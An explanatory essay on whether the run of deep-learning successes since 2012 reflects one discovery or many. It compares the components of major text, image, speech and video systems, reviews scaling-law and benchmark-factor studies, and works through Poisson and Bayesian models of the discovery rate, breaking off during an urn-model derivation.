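# Whether clusters of advances from one technique predict further breakthroughs in machine learning

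## The question and the methods behind it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer adjusts a program to fit examples, instead of following rules that a person wrote. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell says in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* that researchers spent fifty years trying to write intelligent programs by hand, and discovered about a decade ago that training them was easier and worked much better.

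Since 2012, machines have learned to recognise objects in photographs and transcribe speech, then to translate and write text, then to generate pictures, voices and video from written requests. AI100's *What are the most important advances in AI?*, a 2021 chapter from a long-running Stanford study, reported major progress over the previous five years in almost all the standard sub-areas of AI. It attributed most of the visible advances to much the same technology, deep learning with very large amounts of data and computing power.

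People who agree on all of that still draw opposite conclusions. Some see rapid discoveries in many fields and expect them to continue. Others see one discovery with many uses and expect progress to level off when those uses run out.

### One discovery or many

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China who did early work on speech recognition, argued at a public event on 9 October 2018 that AI had seen only one breakthrough in its history, deep learning, Quartz reported. He described the headline stories of machines diagnosing cancer or winning at Go as "mere applications that were run on top of the one breakthrough". He warned the audience not to think "that this is going to be a renaissance age with a zillion discoveries".

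The discovery Lee had in mind dates from 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in the ImageNet challenge. Teams in this contest labelled photographs from a huge collection that Fei-Fei Li had assembled. The Toronto network was the first entry to pass 75% accuracy, and from the next year every winning team used the same approach.

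In *The Four Waves of A.I.*, Lee (2018) argued that AI had moved from an era of discovery to an era of implementation. He wrote that general, human-like intelligence would need dozens of big breakthroughs, and that the field had produced only one in sixty years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he added that practitioners already knew the algorithms well, so the advantage now came from speed, capital and data.

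Lee compared deep learning to electricity and thought it could be applied in a nearly infinite number of domains. Anyone who forecasts that advances will level off must therefore also assume that good applications are limited and running out, which does not follow from the claim that there was one discovery.

His count has also changed. Speaking at Stanford in *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025), Lee named three "big things": deep learning, the transformer, and the generative AI that the transformer made possible. The revision partly reflects new events, since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. But Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, a year before Lee counted only one breakthrough. He had no reason at the time to include it. Recognition of deep learning was also delayed. *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016) attributed the boom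 to "decades-old discoveries". If observers recognise an important method years after its invention, counts of recent discoveries will tend to be too low, and a period may seem quiet only because nobody has yet recognised the important methods invented in it.

The opposing view starts from the same successes. In a review of deep neural networks, Tan and Lim wrote of an "explosion of advances" and called the period a "Renaissance in AI", using the word Lee rejected. Labelling photographs, transcribing speech and playing Go are very different problems, and for decades separate groups of specialists worked on them with separate tools. Deep learning could have failed at any of them. A method that has succeeded on many such problems should have better odds on the next one than a method that has succeeded on only one, and it can probably produce many more advances.

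Applying a method to a new field also takes invention. Researchers had to devise the generative adversarial network before they could generate convincing images. In it, one neural network produces fakes while another tries to tell them from real pictures, and both improve through the contest. The AI100 report called this a major breakthrough in its own right. On this view, a research community that keeps producing such inventions has a skill that remains after any one method is used up.

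Some people accept Lee's premise but reject the gloomy conclusion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that "humanity discovered an algorithm" that improves with more computing power and data, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*. He describes one discovery and sees no plateau ahead, so the number of discoveries and the prospects for growth are separate questions.

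### How the methods work

A neural network is a large formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the units that follow. The design descends from the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s. Modern language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news outlet Transformer.

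A computer sets a neural network's weights through training. It starts with random values, runs an example through the network and measures the error in the output. Backpropagation then works backwards through the formula, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower that error. The computer shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with more examples. Deep learning applies the same procedure to networks with many layers of units, so that later layers can build on what earlier ones detect. In image recognition, for example, the layers may detect edges, then shapes, then faces.

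The transformer is an arrangement of layers that processes a sequence of small pieces called tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. Each layer updates its representation of each token through attention, which mixes in information from other tokens using weights computed from the content. The design suits modern chips because a computer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. It also suits other media, because tokens need not be words.

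Most leading models first go through pretraining, in which they read an enormous body of text and predict the next token at every point. Lee explained to The Economic Club of New York (2024) that the model learns from this because it has too little room to memorise the text, so it has to find patterns that let it predict. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so perfect prediction would score zero.

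OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports values measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the models assigned the correct token a typical probability (geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. The steps look small. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

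Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model, often given in FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs to relate compute, model size or data to loss. In its simplest form it reads

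L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the compute, E a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b constants found by fitting. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11%. The curve has no cliff in it, but every further step costs ten times as much as the one before. Whether that counts as steady progress or as slow exhaustion depends on how fast compute grows and on what a small drop in loss buys. OpenAI does not know where the floor lies for its own data.

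Diffusion models, which generate many of today's images and videos, learn a different task. Engineers add random noise to training pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, usually guided by a written description. The task is new, but the network is still deep, and engineers still train it with backpropagation.

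Reinforcement learning trains a system through trial and error rather than examples. The system acts, receives a score and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers have recently used it to turn pretrained language models into reasoning models by rewarding them for working through intermediate steps to a correct answer.

### Four things called progress

Discussions of progress in AI can easily confuse the rate of discovery with the number of derived advances. The rate of discovery is the number of new underlying methods that appear per year, where an underlying method is a technique that leads to several later advances, as the transformer has. Derived advances are the successes people get by applying, adapting or enlarging an existing method. There can be very many of them even when the rate of discovery is close to zero.

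The rate of capability improvement describes how quickly systems get better at what they do, regardless of the methods used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, while the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks with few attempts allowed, stayed on a linear trend. How far one method can go is a question about its plateau, a lasting slowdown in the gains it produces on a stated measure.

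Discoveries that people make with AI are also a separate matter. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp acceleration in the public discovery of software vulnerabilities, a milder one in mathematics and no dramatic one in optimisation problems. None of these discoveries is a new machine learning technique, though better research tools may eventually lead to some.

Capability can rise sharply while the rate of discovery is zero, as happened between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, though this is a narrow view of one product line. Pachocki describes GPT-2 as arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, yet it used no new underlying method. It was a transformer of essentially the same design, trained in the same way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*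 puts the typical increase in size between GPT generations in those years at roughly a hundredfold.

The reverse happened later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The company's gains over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the turn to reasoning models. Pachocki confirms that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises capability without changing the loss.

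The flat stretch is weaker evidence of exhaustion than it looks. Some of it may be an artefact, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period and the sample of unseen data was small. OpenAI was also pushing pretraining less hard. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor because the company was short of chips and had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. From GPT-5.3 onwards the loss fell again, steeply, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. An observer in 2025 with only this curve could easily have mistaken the three-year pause for a plateau.

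Reasoning models are also hard to classify. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and Pachocki describes the work as drawing out an ability that GPT-4 already had, which would make them a derived advance. Yet they opened a new way to convert compute into capability and changed the pace on most of Epoch AI's measures, as one would expect of a new underlying method. Whether they count as a discovery determines whether the last few years look productive or Lee's tally stays almost unchanged, so any evidence about the rate of discovery needs a rule for cases like this one.

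### What each reading predicts

The burst of success across many fields that started the argument is consistent with both readings. It could come from a productive run of discoveries, or from one very general discovery applied in one field after another. Today's rapid gains in capability are also consistent with both readings, because a single method can deliver such gains for as long as it has room to improve.

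They differ on what explains the successes and what comes next. If there was one discovery, systems for text, images, sound and video should share their essential parts. Successes should cluster in the years after the method appears, starting in fields with plentiful data, and then become less frequent. Researchers should increasingly publish refinements and applications, with fewer departures from the standard approach, and gains in efficiency should come from a few changes or from scale alone. The pessimistic forecast also requires capability gains to slow at some point and stay slow, even if compute keeps growing, until somebody finds another underlying method.

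If discoveries really are arriving quickly, the later successes should depend on components that the earlier systems lacked, and removing those components should greatly reduce performance. New methods should keep appearing as often as before, even after the obvious uses of the old ones are taken. When progress from one method slows, another should already be producing gains, so that overall capability hardly slows at all.

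Altman's position includes items from both lists. It implies that systems share parts and that few methods are new, but also that growth continues as long as compute and data keep increasing. Proof that modern systems are all variations on one design would therefore support Lee's account of the past, but establishing a plateau would require evidence about how much more progress that design can produce.

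## What text, image, audio and video systems have in common

Lee's account implies that systems for different media share their main parts. This is easy to check because developers have published enough about several landmark systems to compare them.

### Five systems, part by part

GPT-3 is the text system. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) took the transformer from GPT-2, restricted attention in some layers to nearby tokens, and enlarged the model to 175 billion parameters. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages.

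In 2020 the standard tool for recognising images was the convolutional network, a 1989 design that slides small filters across a picture. It builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), drops nearly all of this built-in structure. It cuts a picture into small squares and treats each square as a token in an otherwise standard transformer. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on about 300 million labelled images, it reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, level with the best convolutional network, and needed about a fifth of the chip time.

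In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) built the speech recogniser Whisper from an off-the-shelf transformer so that gains from more data would not be mistaken for gains from a better design. They used 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings from the internet, while an earlier effort to pool existing datasets had reached 5,140 hours. Whisper receives sound as a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each frequency band carries over time. The English-only version uses GPT-2's tokeniser for its text.

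Image generators look less like GPT-3. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described the method behind Stable Diffusion. One network compresses each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers. A second network learns to remove noise from these compressed pictures, and the first turns the result back into pixels. The denoising network consists mainly of convolutions. The transformer's only role is to encode the written request, which attention layers pass to the denoising network.

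OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes Sora, which compresses video in a similar way, cuts it into patches that extend over space and time, and removes the noise with a transformer. OpenAI withheld the details of the model, so the last column below has gaps.

| Component | Date | GPT-3 (text) | Vision Transformer (image recognition) | Whisper (speech) | Stable Diffusion (images) | Sora (video) |
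|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | by the 1980s | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convolution | 1989 | no | no | two input layers | yes | not disclosed |
| Variational autoencoder (learned compression) | 2013 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Adversarial training | 2014 | no | no | no | in the compressor | not disclosed |
| Diffusion | 2015 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Text tokens made of word parts | 2015 | yes | no | yes | for the request | not disclosed |
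| Transformer | 2017 | yes | yes | yes | for the request | yes |
| Discrete codes for images and sound | 2017 | no | no | no | in one variant | not disclosed |
| Large-scale pretraining | by 2018 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Image patches as tokens | 2020 | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Contrastive image–text training | by 2021 | no | no | no | in the public release | not disclosed |

Discrete codes represent pictures and sounds as strings of symbols from a fixed set, somewhat like letters in an alphabet. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) trained a network to turn images, video and speech into such codes, so that a model built for sequences could predict them. Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues (2021) did the same for general audio, including music, in *SoundStream*.

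Contrastive training teaches a model to give an image and its caption similar representations, and mismatched images and captions dissimilar ones. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) presents CLIP as a simplified version of an earlier method, ConVIRT. The public release of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder to process users' prompts.

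The only components that all five systems share are backpropagation and large-scale pretraining, and their pretraining is more alike in the quantity of data than in the task. GPT-3 predicted the next token, the Vision Transformer learned from labels, Whisper learned from transcripts, and the two generators learned to remove noise. The transformer is the main network in every system except Stable Diffusion.

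That exception did not last. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the convolutional denoiser with a transformer and found that image quality improved consistently with more computation. Sora uses their design. By August 2026, the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) described diffusion transformers as a dominant family and said that nearly all large image and video generators now work on compressed data. Text and image generators have more in common today than they did in 2021. The premise that the advances share a method is therefore mostly right, and more accurate than it was then.

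### Counting the discoveries

It is still unclear how many discoveries the table contains. If deep learning counts as a single discovery, the table contains one. Researchers had backpropagation and layered networks long before 2012, so by this count the rate of discovery since then is zero.

If the transformer, diffusion and large-scale pretraining count separately, there are three techniques, all dating from 2015 to 2018. Google researchers developed the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015) introduced diffusion, using mathematics borrowed from physics. The transformer and diffusion can each be used without the other, as GPT-3 and the original Stable Diffusion denoiser show.

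If every row counts as a breakthrough, there are eleven, and nine of them date from 2013 to 2021, about one a year. So depending on what counts, the same five systems can show no breakthroughs, a short burst followed by none, or a steady series.

Nothing about these systems determines the right level at which to count discoveries. One could count "learning from examples" as the discovery, which is broader than deep learning and includes statistical methods far older than neural networks. One could also split diffusion into the noise-removal task, the network that performs it and the tricks that steer it. The definition of an underlying method narrows the choice a little, because it requires that several later advances descend from the method. The transformer easily qualifies, but so do adversarial training and discrete codes, and people can disagree about how many advances count as "several".

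The gap after 2021 is also weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks. Components often take years to be used in a landmark system, and diffusion took about six. The newest system in the table dates from early 2024, so a method from 2022 had little chance of being included.

The most useful level for a forecast is probably the one at which a field that gets stuck has to find something new. Image generation is an example.

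### How diffusion replaced adversarial networks

In early 2021, generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to generate images and another to tell them from real ones, still produced the best artificial images on most tests. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reports that their training often collapsed unless engineers tuned it carefully, and that their images missed some of the variety in the training data. These faults made GANs hard to scale up and apply to new domains. Rombach and colleagues found that GANs' good results came mostly on datasets of fairly similar images.

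A diffusion model has a simpler task, which is to estimate the random noise ε in a picture. Training minimises

‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖²

which is the squared difference between the estimated and the actual noise. Here x_t is the noisy picture, t indicates how much noise it contains, and ε_θ is the network. The target stays the same throughout, whereas each adversarial network trains against an opponent that keeps changing.

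Diffusion needed years of further work. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which Dhariwal and Nichol count as a breakthrough, produced good images, but diffusion still trailed adversarial networks on large and varied datasets. Dhariwal and Nichol suspected this was partly because researchers had spent years refining adversarial networks. They tested changes to the denoising network one at a time, and one that helped was a building block from BigGAN, a leading adversarial system. They also added guidance. At each denoising step, a separate classifier computes which small change would make the picture look more like, say, a flamingo, and the program shifts the picture that way.

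They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower, and therefore better, when an image-recognition network's representations of generated and real images have more similar statistics.

| ImageNet resolution | BigGAN-deep | Diffusion without guidance | Diffusion with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128×128 | 6.02 | 5.91 | 2.97 |
| 256×256 | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 |
| 512×512 | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 |

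Without guidance, diffusion would have done much worse than adversarial networks at the two higher resolutions. With guidance, it did better at every size and also covered more of the variety in the real photographs. It was slower, because it ran its network up to 250 times per picture, while an adversarial network needs one pass. Rombach and colleagues put the training time for the most powerful earlier diffusion models at 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end chip, and they compressed the pictures first to reduce it.

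It is less certain that adversarial networks had reached their limit. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) compared StyleGAN-XL, a later adversarial network, with Peebles and Xie's diffusion transformer. StyleGAN-XL generated images of comparable quality, faster and with about a quarter of the parameters (166 million against 675 million). The comparison did not test the main complaints about adversarial networks, which were that they were hard to train and hard to extend to new kinds of pictures. But it suggests that the field left them partly because diffusion was easier to work with, and not because they could not improve further. Stable Diffusion's compressor and SoundStream still use adversarial training to keep their output sharp.

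This episode supports counting techniques more finely than Lee does. Image generators improved after 2020 because researchers had a different method available, published six years before it took the lead. A forecaster who treated deep learning as a single discovery would have recorded nothing new. But the new method still used a deep network trained with backpropagation, and within two years that network was also a transformer, so researchers did not have to look outside deep learning.

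### One formula for several media

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether systems that share parts also respond similarly to more compute. They trained transformers to predict the next token in images, video, images paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems, and compared the results with earlier ones for language. The models for images, video and mathematics were essentially identical except for sequence length.

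The scaling law given earlier, L(C) = E + a·C^(−b), fitted every kind of data. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), a study from Amazon, then found the same form for speech, using models trained on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next few hundredths of a second of sound. The last column below is calculated from the exponents.

| Data | Exponent b | Cut in loss above the floor from ten times the compute |
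|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.048 | 10% (no floor found) |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.16 | 31% |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% |
| Images with captions (image part) | 0.15–0.16 | 29–31% |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | 32% |
| Speech, transformer | 0.197 | 36% |
| Speech, LSTM | 0.167 | 32% |

The scaling exponent for language cannot be compared directly with the others. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a floor for language loss, so its exponent describes the whole loss, including any part that no model could remove. Subtracting a floor would raise the exponent, so the comparison makes language seem to improve more slowly than it does.

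The shared form is impressive but easy to overrate, because a formula with three adjustable constants can fit many smooth, flattening curves. The exponents also differ by a factor of about two, even with language excluded, and most of that range appears among images that differ only in resolution. So a slope measured on one dataset is a poor guide to the slope on another, even in the same medium.

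The media were more alike in how model size scaled with compute. The best number of parameters grew roughly as C^0.7 in every medium, where C is the compute budget, so ten times the compute called for a model about five times as large. The fitted exponents ranged only from 0.64 to 0.75. But Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind later estimated an exponent nearer 0.5 for language, so some of the agreement may have come from the way OpenAI trained all these models.

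The speech results are the most useful for identifying the shared factor. The LSTM, an older network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a running memory, followed the same scaling law as the transformer and approached the same floor. Droppo and Elibol took this as a sign that the data sets the floor, not the network. The LSTM performed better at small sizes, but the transformer improved more with each increase in compute. If a design without attention scales in the same way, the regularity cannot come from the transformer alone. It seems to be a general property of large networks trained on prediction, which favours counting deep learning as one technique.

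A model's loss on a prediction task is related to its usefulness, but the two are not the same. Henighan and colleagues retrained their image generators to label photographs and found that labelling kept improving with model size, even when the generators' loss was close to its lowest possible value. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) extended the approach from loss to tests of grammar and meaning in speech. Progress in products can also be uneven even when a smooth law fits the experiments, as the flat years in OpenAI's loss record illustrate.

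### One factor behind benchmark scores

The other statistical evidence comes from benchmark scores. Principal component analysis takes a table of models' scores on different benchmarks and finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that explains the most variation between models. If the models that are good at arithmetic are also good at coding and general knowledge, the first component will explain most of the variation. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would explain about 20% of the variation across five benchmarks and about 3% across thirty, given a large sample of models.

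Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto ran this analysis on 77 openly available models and eight benchmarks in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpreted the second component as reasoning and the third as programming. Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

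Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained an even larger share, 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. It explained only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used newer and more varied tests, including video questions, computer use and a factory-building game. A wider range of tasks leaves more for other components to explain. Half is still far more than chance would produce with that many benchmarks, and Epoch AI considers the pattern strong enough to combine 41 benchmarks into a single capability score.

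The common factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share peaked at 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and fell to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The drop would fit the view that reasoning was a separate advance that improved some skills more than others. But the last group contains just four models, too few to establish a second factor. By then, models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of the older benchmarks, where the remaining differences are largely noise. The drop is mainly a reason to repeat the analysis with more models.

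These studies are also limited to language models, tested mostly on text and code, and leave out speech recognisers and image generators. They can indicate whether one model's skills improve together, but the scaling experiments are much better evidence for a link between text, sound and video.

### Money as a common cause

Scores can rise together without any shared method. If a company hired separate teams for coding, mathematics and law and doubled all their budgets every year, its models would improve in all three areas at once, even if each team used its own techniques. A principal component analysis of the scores would find one strong factor, which would reflect the growing budgets.

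The data are consistent with this. The component that Ruan and colleagues extracted follows compute closely within each model family. Release date has a similar effect, because later models tend to be better at everything than earlier ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and warned that compute and release date inflate such figures, especially when a benchmark includes models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Krakauer adds that the models learn from overlapping web data and that laboratories work to raise their scores on known tests.

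Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability drives all the scores, from a "contingent" one, in which developers pay for each ability separately because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. The second component in its data, the "Claudiness" of the title, was barely distinguishable from noise but mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were strong at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, roughly in line with what Anthropic was thought to prioritise. If one ability drove all the scores, that focus should have improved their mathematics too, so the pattern is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also seems to fit that explanation better, although such training could still improve performance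 on other tasks.

This problem affects the scaling experiments less, because the researchers set the compute themselves and used nearly the same network for each medium. The experiments show that one procedure can predict pictures, sound and text better when given more compute, but not how much of the progress since 2012 came from that procedure and how much came from companies' increased spending on every field at once.

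Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data, to see whether the general factor still predicts their scores. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the training data contained. Until that question is answered, a slowdown across every field would be hard to interpret, since a cut in spending could produce the same pattern as a shared method reaching its limits.

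## What a run of related successes says about the rate of discovery

The components of modern systems and their benchmark scores are not enough to establish how many discoveries led to the successes since 2012. That number affects forecasts of further breakthroughs, and elementary probability theory shows by how much.

### Many discoveries or one fertile one

The simplest model of discovery is a Poisson process, in which new methods appear at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that none appears in s years is then e^(−λs). If each method leads to an average of m derived advances, spread over the following years, the derived advances form a Poisson cluster process. Their long-run average rate is λm per year.

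The average number of advances a year is the number of new methods a year multiplied by the number of advances from each, so a count of advances alone cannot show how often new methods are discovered. A field with 0.8 new methods a year and one advance from each will average eight advances a decade, as will a field with 0.1 new methods a year and eight advances from each. Yet the chance of at least one new method in the next five years is 98% in the first field and 39% in the second.

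Averaged over many decades, both fields produce four derived advances every five years. But where discoveries are rare, the number in any given five years depends heavily on the age of the latest method. A young method with many untried uses could produce far more than four, and one that is nearly used up could produce none.

The timing of advances is more informative than their total. Suppose new methods arrive as a Poisson process with a constant rate. If each method brings exactly one advance, the variance of the number of advances per decade equals its mean. If each brings exactly m, the advances come in bunches, and over long periods the variance is m times the mean, which statisticians call overdispersion. Measuring a variance takes many decades, and the deep learning boom is only about fourteen years old, so researchers have to trace which advances descend from which method or turn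 to longer records from other technologies.

### What a correlated success adds

Related successes still count as evidence, but each one adds less than an independent success would. Suppose that each success is a noisy measurement of one underlying quantity, such as how readily the field solves hard problems, and that any two measurements have a correlation of r. The average of n such measurements has a variance of

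σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

where σ² is the variance of a single measurement. With independent measurements it would be σ²/n. The effective number of independent observations is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight successes with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent successes. More successes of the same kind add little, because this effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25 here. A single success from an unrelated method would add almost as much as the first eight together.

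The value of 0.8 is an assumption, and there is no obvious way to measure r for technical advances. Epoch AI's correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks cannot be used instead, because it compares models' scores, not the origins of advances.

### Eight advances in ten years

For example, suppose a forecaster counts eight advances in ten years: recognising photographs, transcribing speech, translating, writing text, playing Go, and generating pictures, voices and video. The forecaster wants to estimate the chance that at least one further underlying method will appear in the next five years.

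Nobody knows λ, so the calculation starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the forecaster believes about λ before looking at the record. Gamma distributions describe positive quantities, and a convenient choice is the one with shape 1/2 and rate 0, which is proportional to λ^(−1/2). This prior has about as much influence as half an event observed in zero time.

If n new methods appeared during the ten years, the probability of that record is proportional to λ^n·e^(−10λ). Multiplying this by the prior gives

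λ^(n − 1/2)·e^(−10λ)

which is another gamma distribution, with shape n + 1/2 and rate 10. Its mean is (n + 1/2)/10 methods a year. For any particular λ, the chance of no new method in five years is e^(−5λ). Averaged over the whole distribution, that chance is (10/15)^(n + 1/2), so the chance of at least one new method is

1 − (10/15)^(n + 1/2)

The answer now depends entirely on how many discoveries the eight advances represent.

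| Discoveries behind the eight advances | Mean estimate of λ (per year) | 90% range for λ | Chance of a new method within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 0.85 | 0.43–1.38 | 97% |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.06–0.55 | 64% |
| One | 0.15 | 0.02–0.39 | 46% |

These numbers illustrate the reasoning and are not a forecast. The list of eight and the ten-year period are arbitrary, and the constant rate is a simplification.

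Under these assumptions, even someone who agrees with Lee that there was a single discovery (the bottom row) should put the odds of another within five years at nearly even, because a single event leaves the rate very uncertain. The 90% range runs from one new method in nearly sixty years to one every two and a half years.

A forecaster who is unsure about the count can average the results, and weighting each row equally gives 69%. Replacing n with the effective number of 1.2 gives about 50%, but this is a rough shortcut because the formula for the effective number applies to averages, not to counts of events.

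With so little data, the choice of prior also matters. A flat prior, which has a shape of 1 instead of 1/2, raises the bottom figure from 46% to 56% but leaves the top one at 97%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives a more extreme example using Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt at (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2). At the 1956 Dartmouth Conference, usually considered the start of the field, the rule would have given a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence within a year.

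### How the record can mislead

The ten-year calculation assumes the starting date was picked at random. But people start counting in 2012 because deep learning won the ImageNet contest that year. The event that prompted them to look was certain to fall inside the period, so it is not evidence of how often such events happen, and a careful forecaster would leave it out. Doing so lowers the chance only from 97% to 95% if the eight advances are separate discoveries, since seven remain, but from 46% to 18% if they all come from one discovery, since none remain.

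Starting the count much earlier has an even larger effect. Lee counted one breakthrough in sixty years, and the same formula then gives an 11% chance of another in the next five. But a constant rate is hard to believe over a period that long. As Epoch AI points out, someone who started counting in ancient times would have to assume that people then were as likely to build a thinking machine in any given year as people are today.

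Lists of successes also leave out the failures. Suppose the record shows that deep learning succeeded on all eight problems researchers tried. Laplace's rule gives it a 90% chance on the next one. If researchers also tried four problems on which it failed, and these were forgotten, the correct figure is 64%. Optimists who argue that a method with many successes has good odds on its next problem therefore need to know the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

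A similar bias affects the choice of field. If a hundred research fields each produce one new method per decade on average, about two of them will produce four or more in a given decade by chance alone. Journalists and investors will notice those two fields, which will probably have an ordinary decade next. Machine learning attracts attention because it has done well, so some of its apparent productivity may be luck.

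Finally, the rate may change with funding. If discoveries depend on research effort rather than elapsed time, the forecaster should count researcher-years or experiments instead of years. With one discovery on record, if the next five years bring as much effort as the previous ten, the chance of another rises from 46% to 65%. If annual effort instead falls to half its earlier average, the chance drops to 28%. In Tom Davidson's forecasting model, as described by Epoch AI, measuring progress by compute instead of calendar years raises the central estimate of the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2036 from 4% to 15%.

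All of these calculations also assume that one discovery doesn't change the chance of the next, which is doubtful. A new method might help researchers develop others, or it might leave one fewer to find.

### When one novelty opens others

The cluster model assumes that advances derived from a method don't lead to further advances. If each advance instead leads to k more on average, and k is below 1, a family of advances will have 1/(1 − k) members on average, or eight when k is 7/8. If k is above 1, the family may never die out. A run of eight successes could come from either case, but the prospects for further advances would be very different.

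The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman described this kind of growth with the idea of the adjacent possible, which is everything one step away from what already exists. When someone makes one of these things, others come within reach. Tria, Loreto and colleagues turned the idea into a testable model in *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013).

The model uses an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour represents a possible word, song or invention. At the start, every ball has a different colour. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, writes down its colour and puts it back with ρ extra copies, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. If the colour has not been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls in colours not yet in the urn.

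Let D be the number of different colours drawn after t steps. Every novelty uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1, so the urn contains roughly νD balls of undrawn colours. In total it contains about (ν + 1)D + ρt balls. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is the ratio of the two:

dD/dt ≈ νD / ((ν + 1)D + ρt)

If ρ is larger than ν, the ρt term comes to dominate the bottom of the fraction, and the solution is

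D ∝ t^(ν/ρ)

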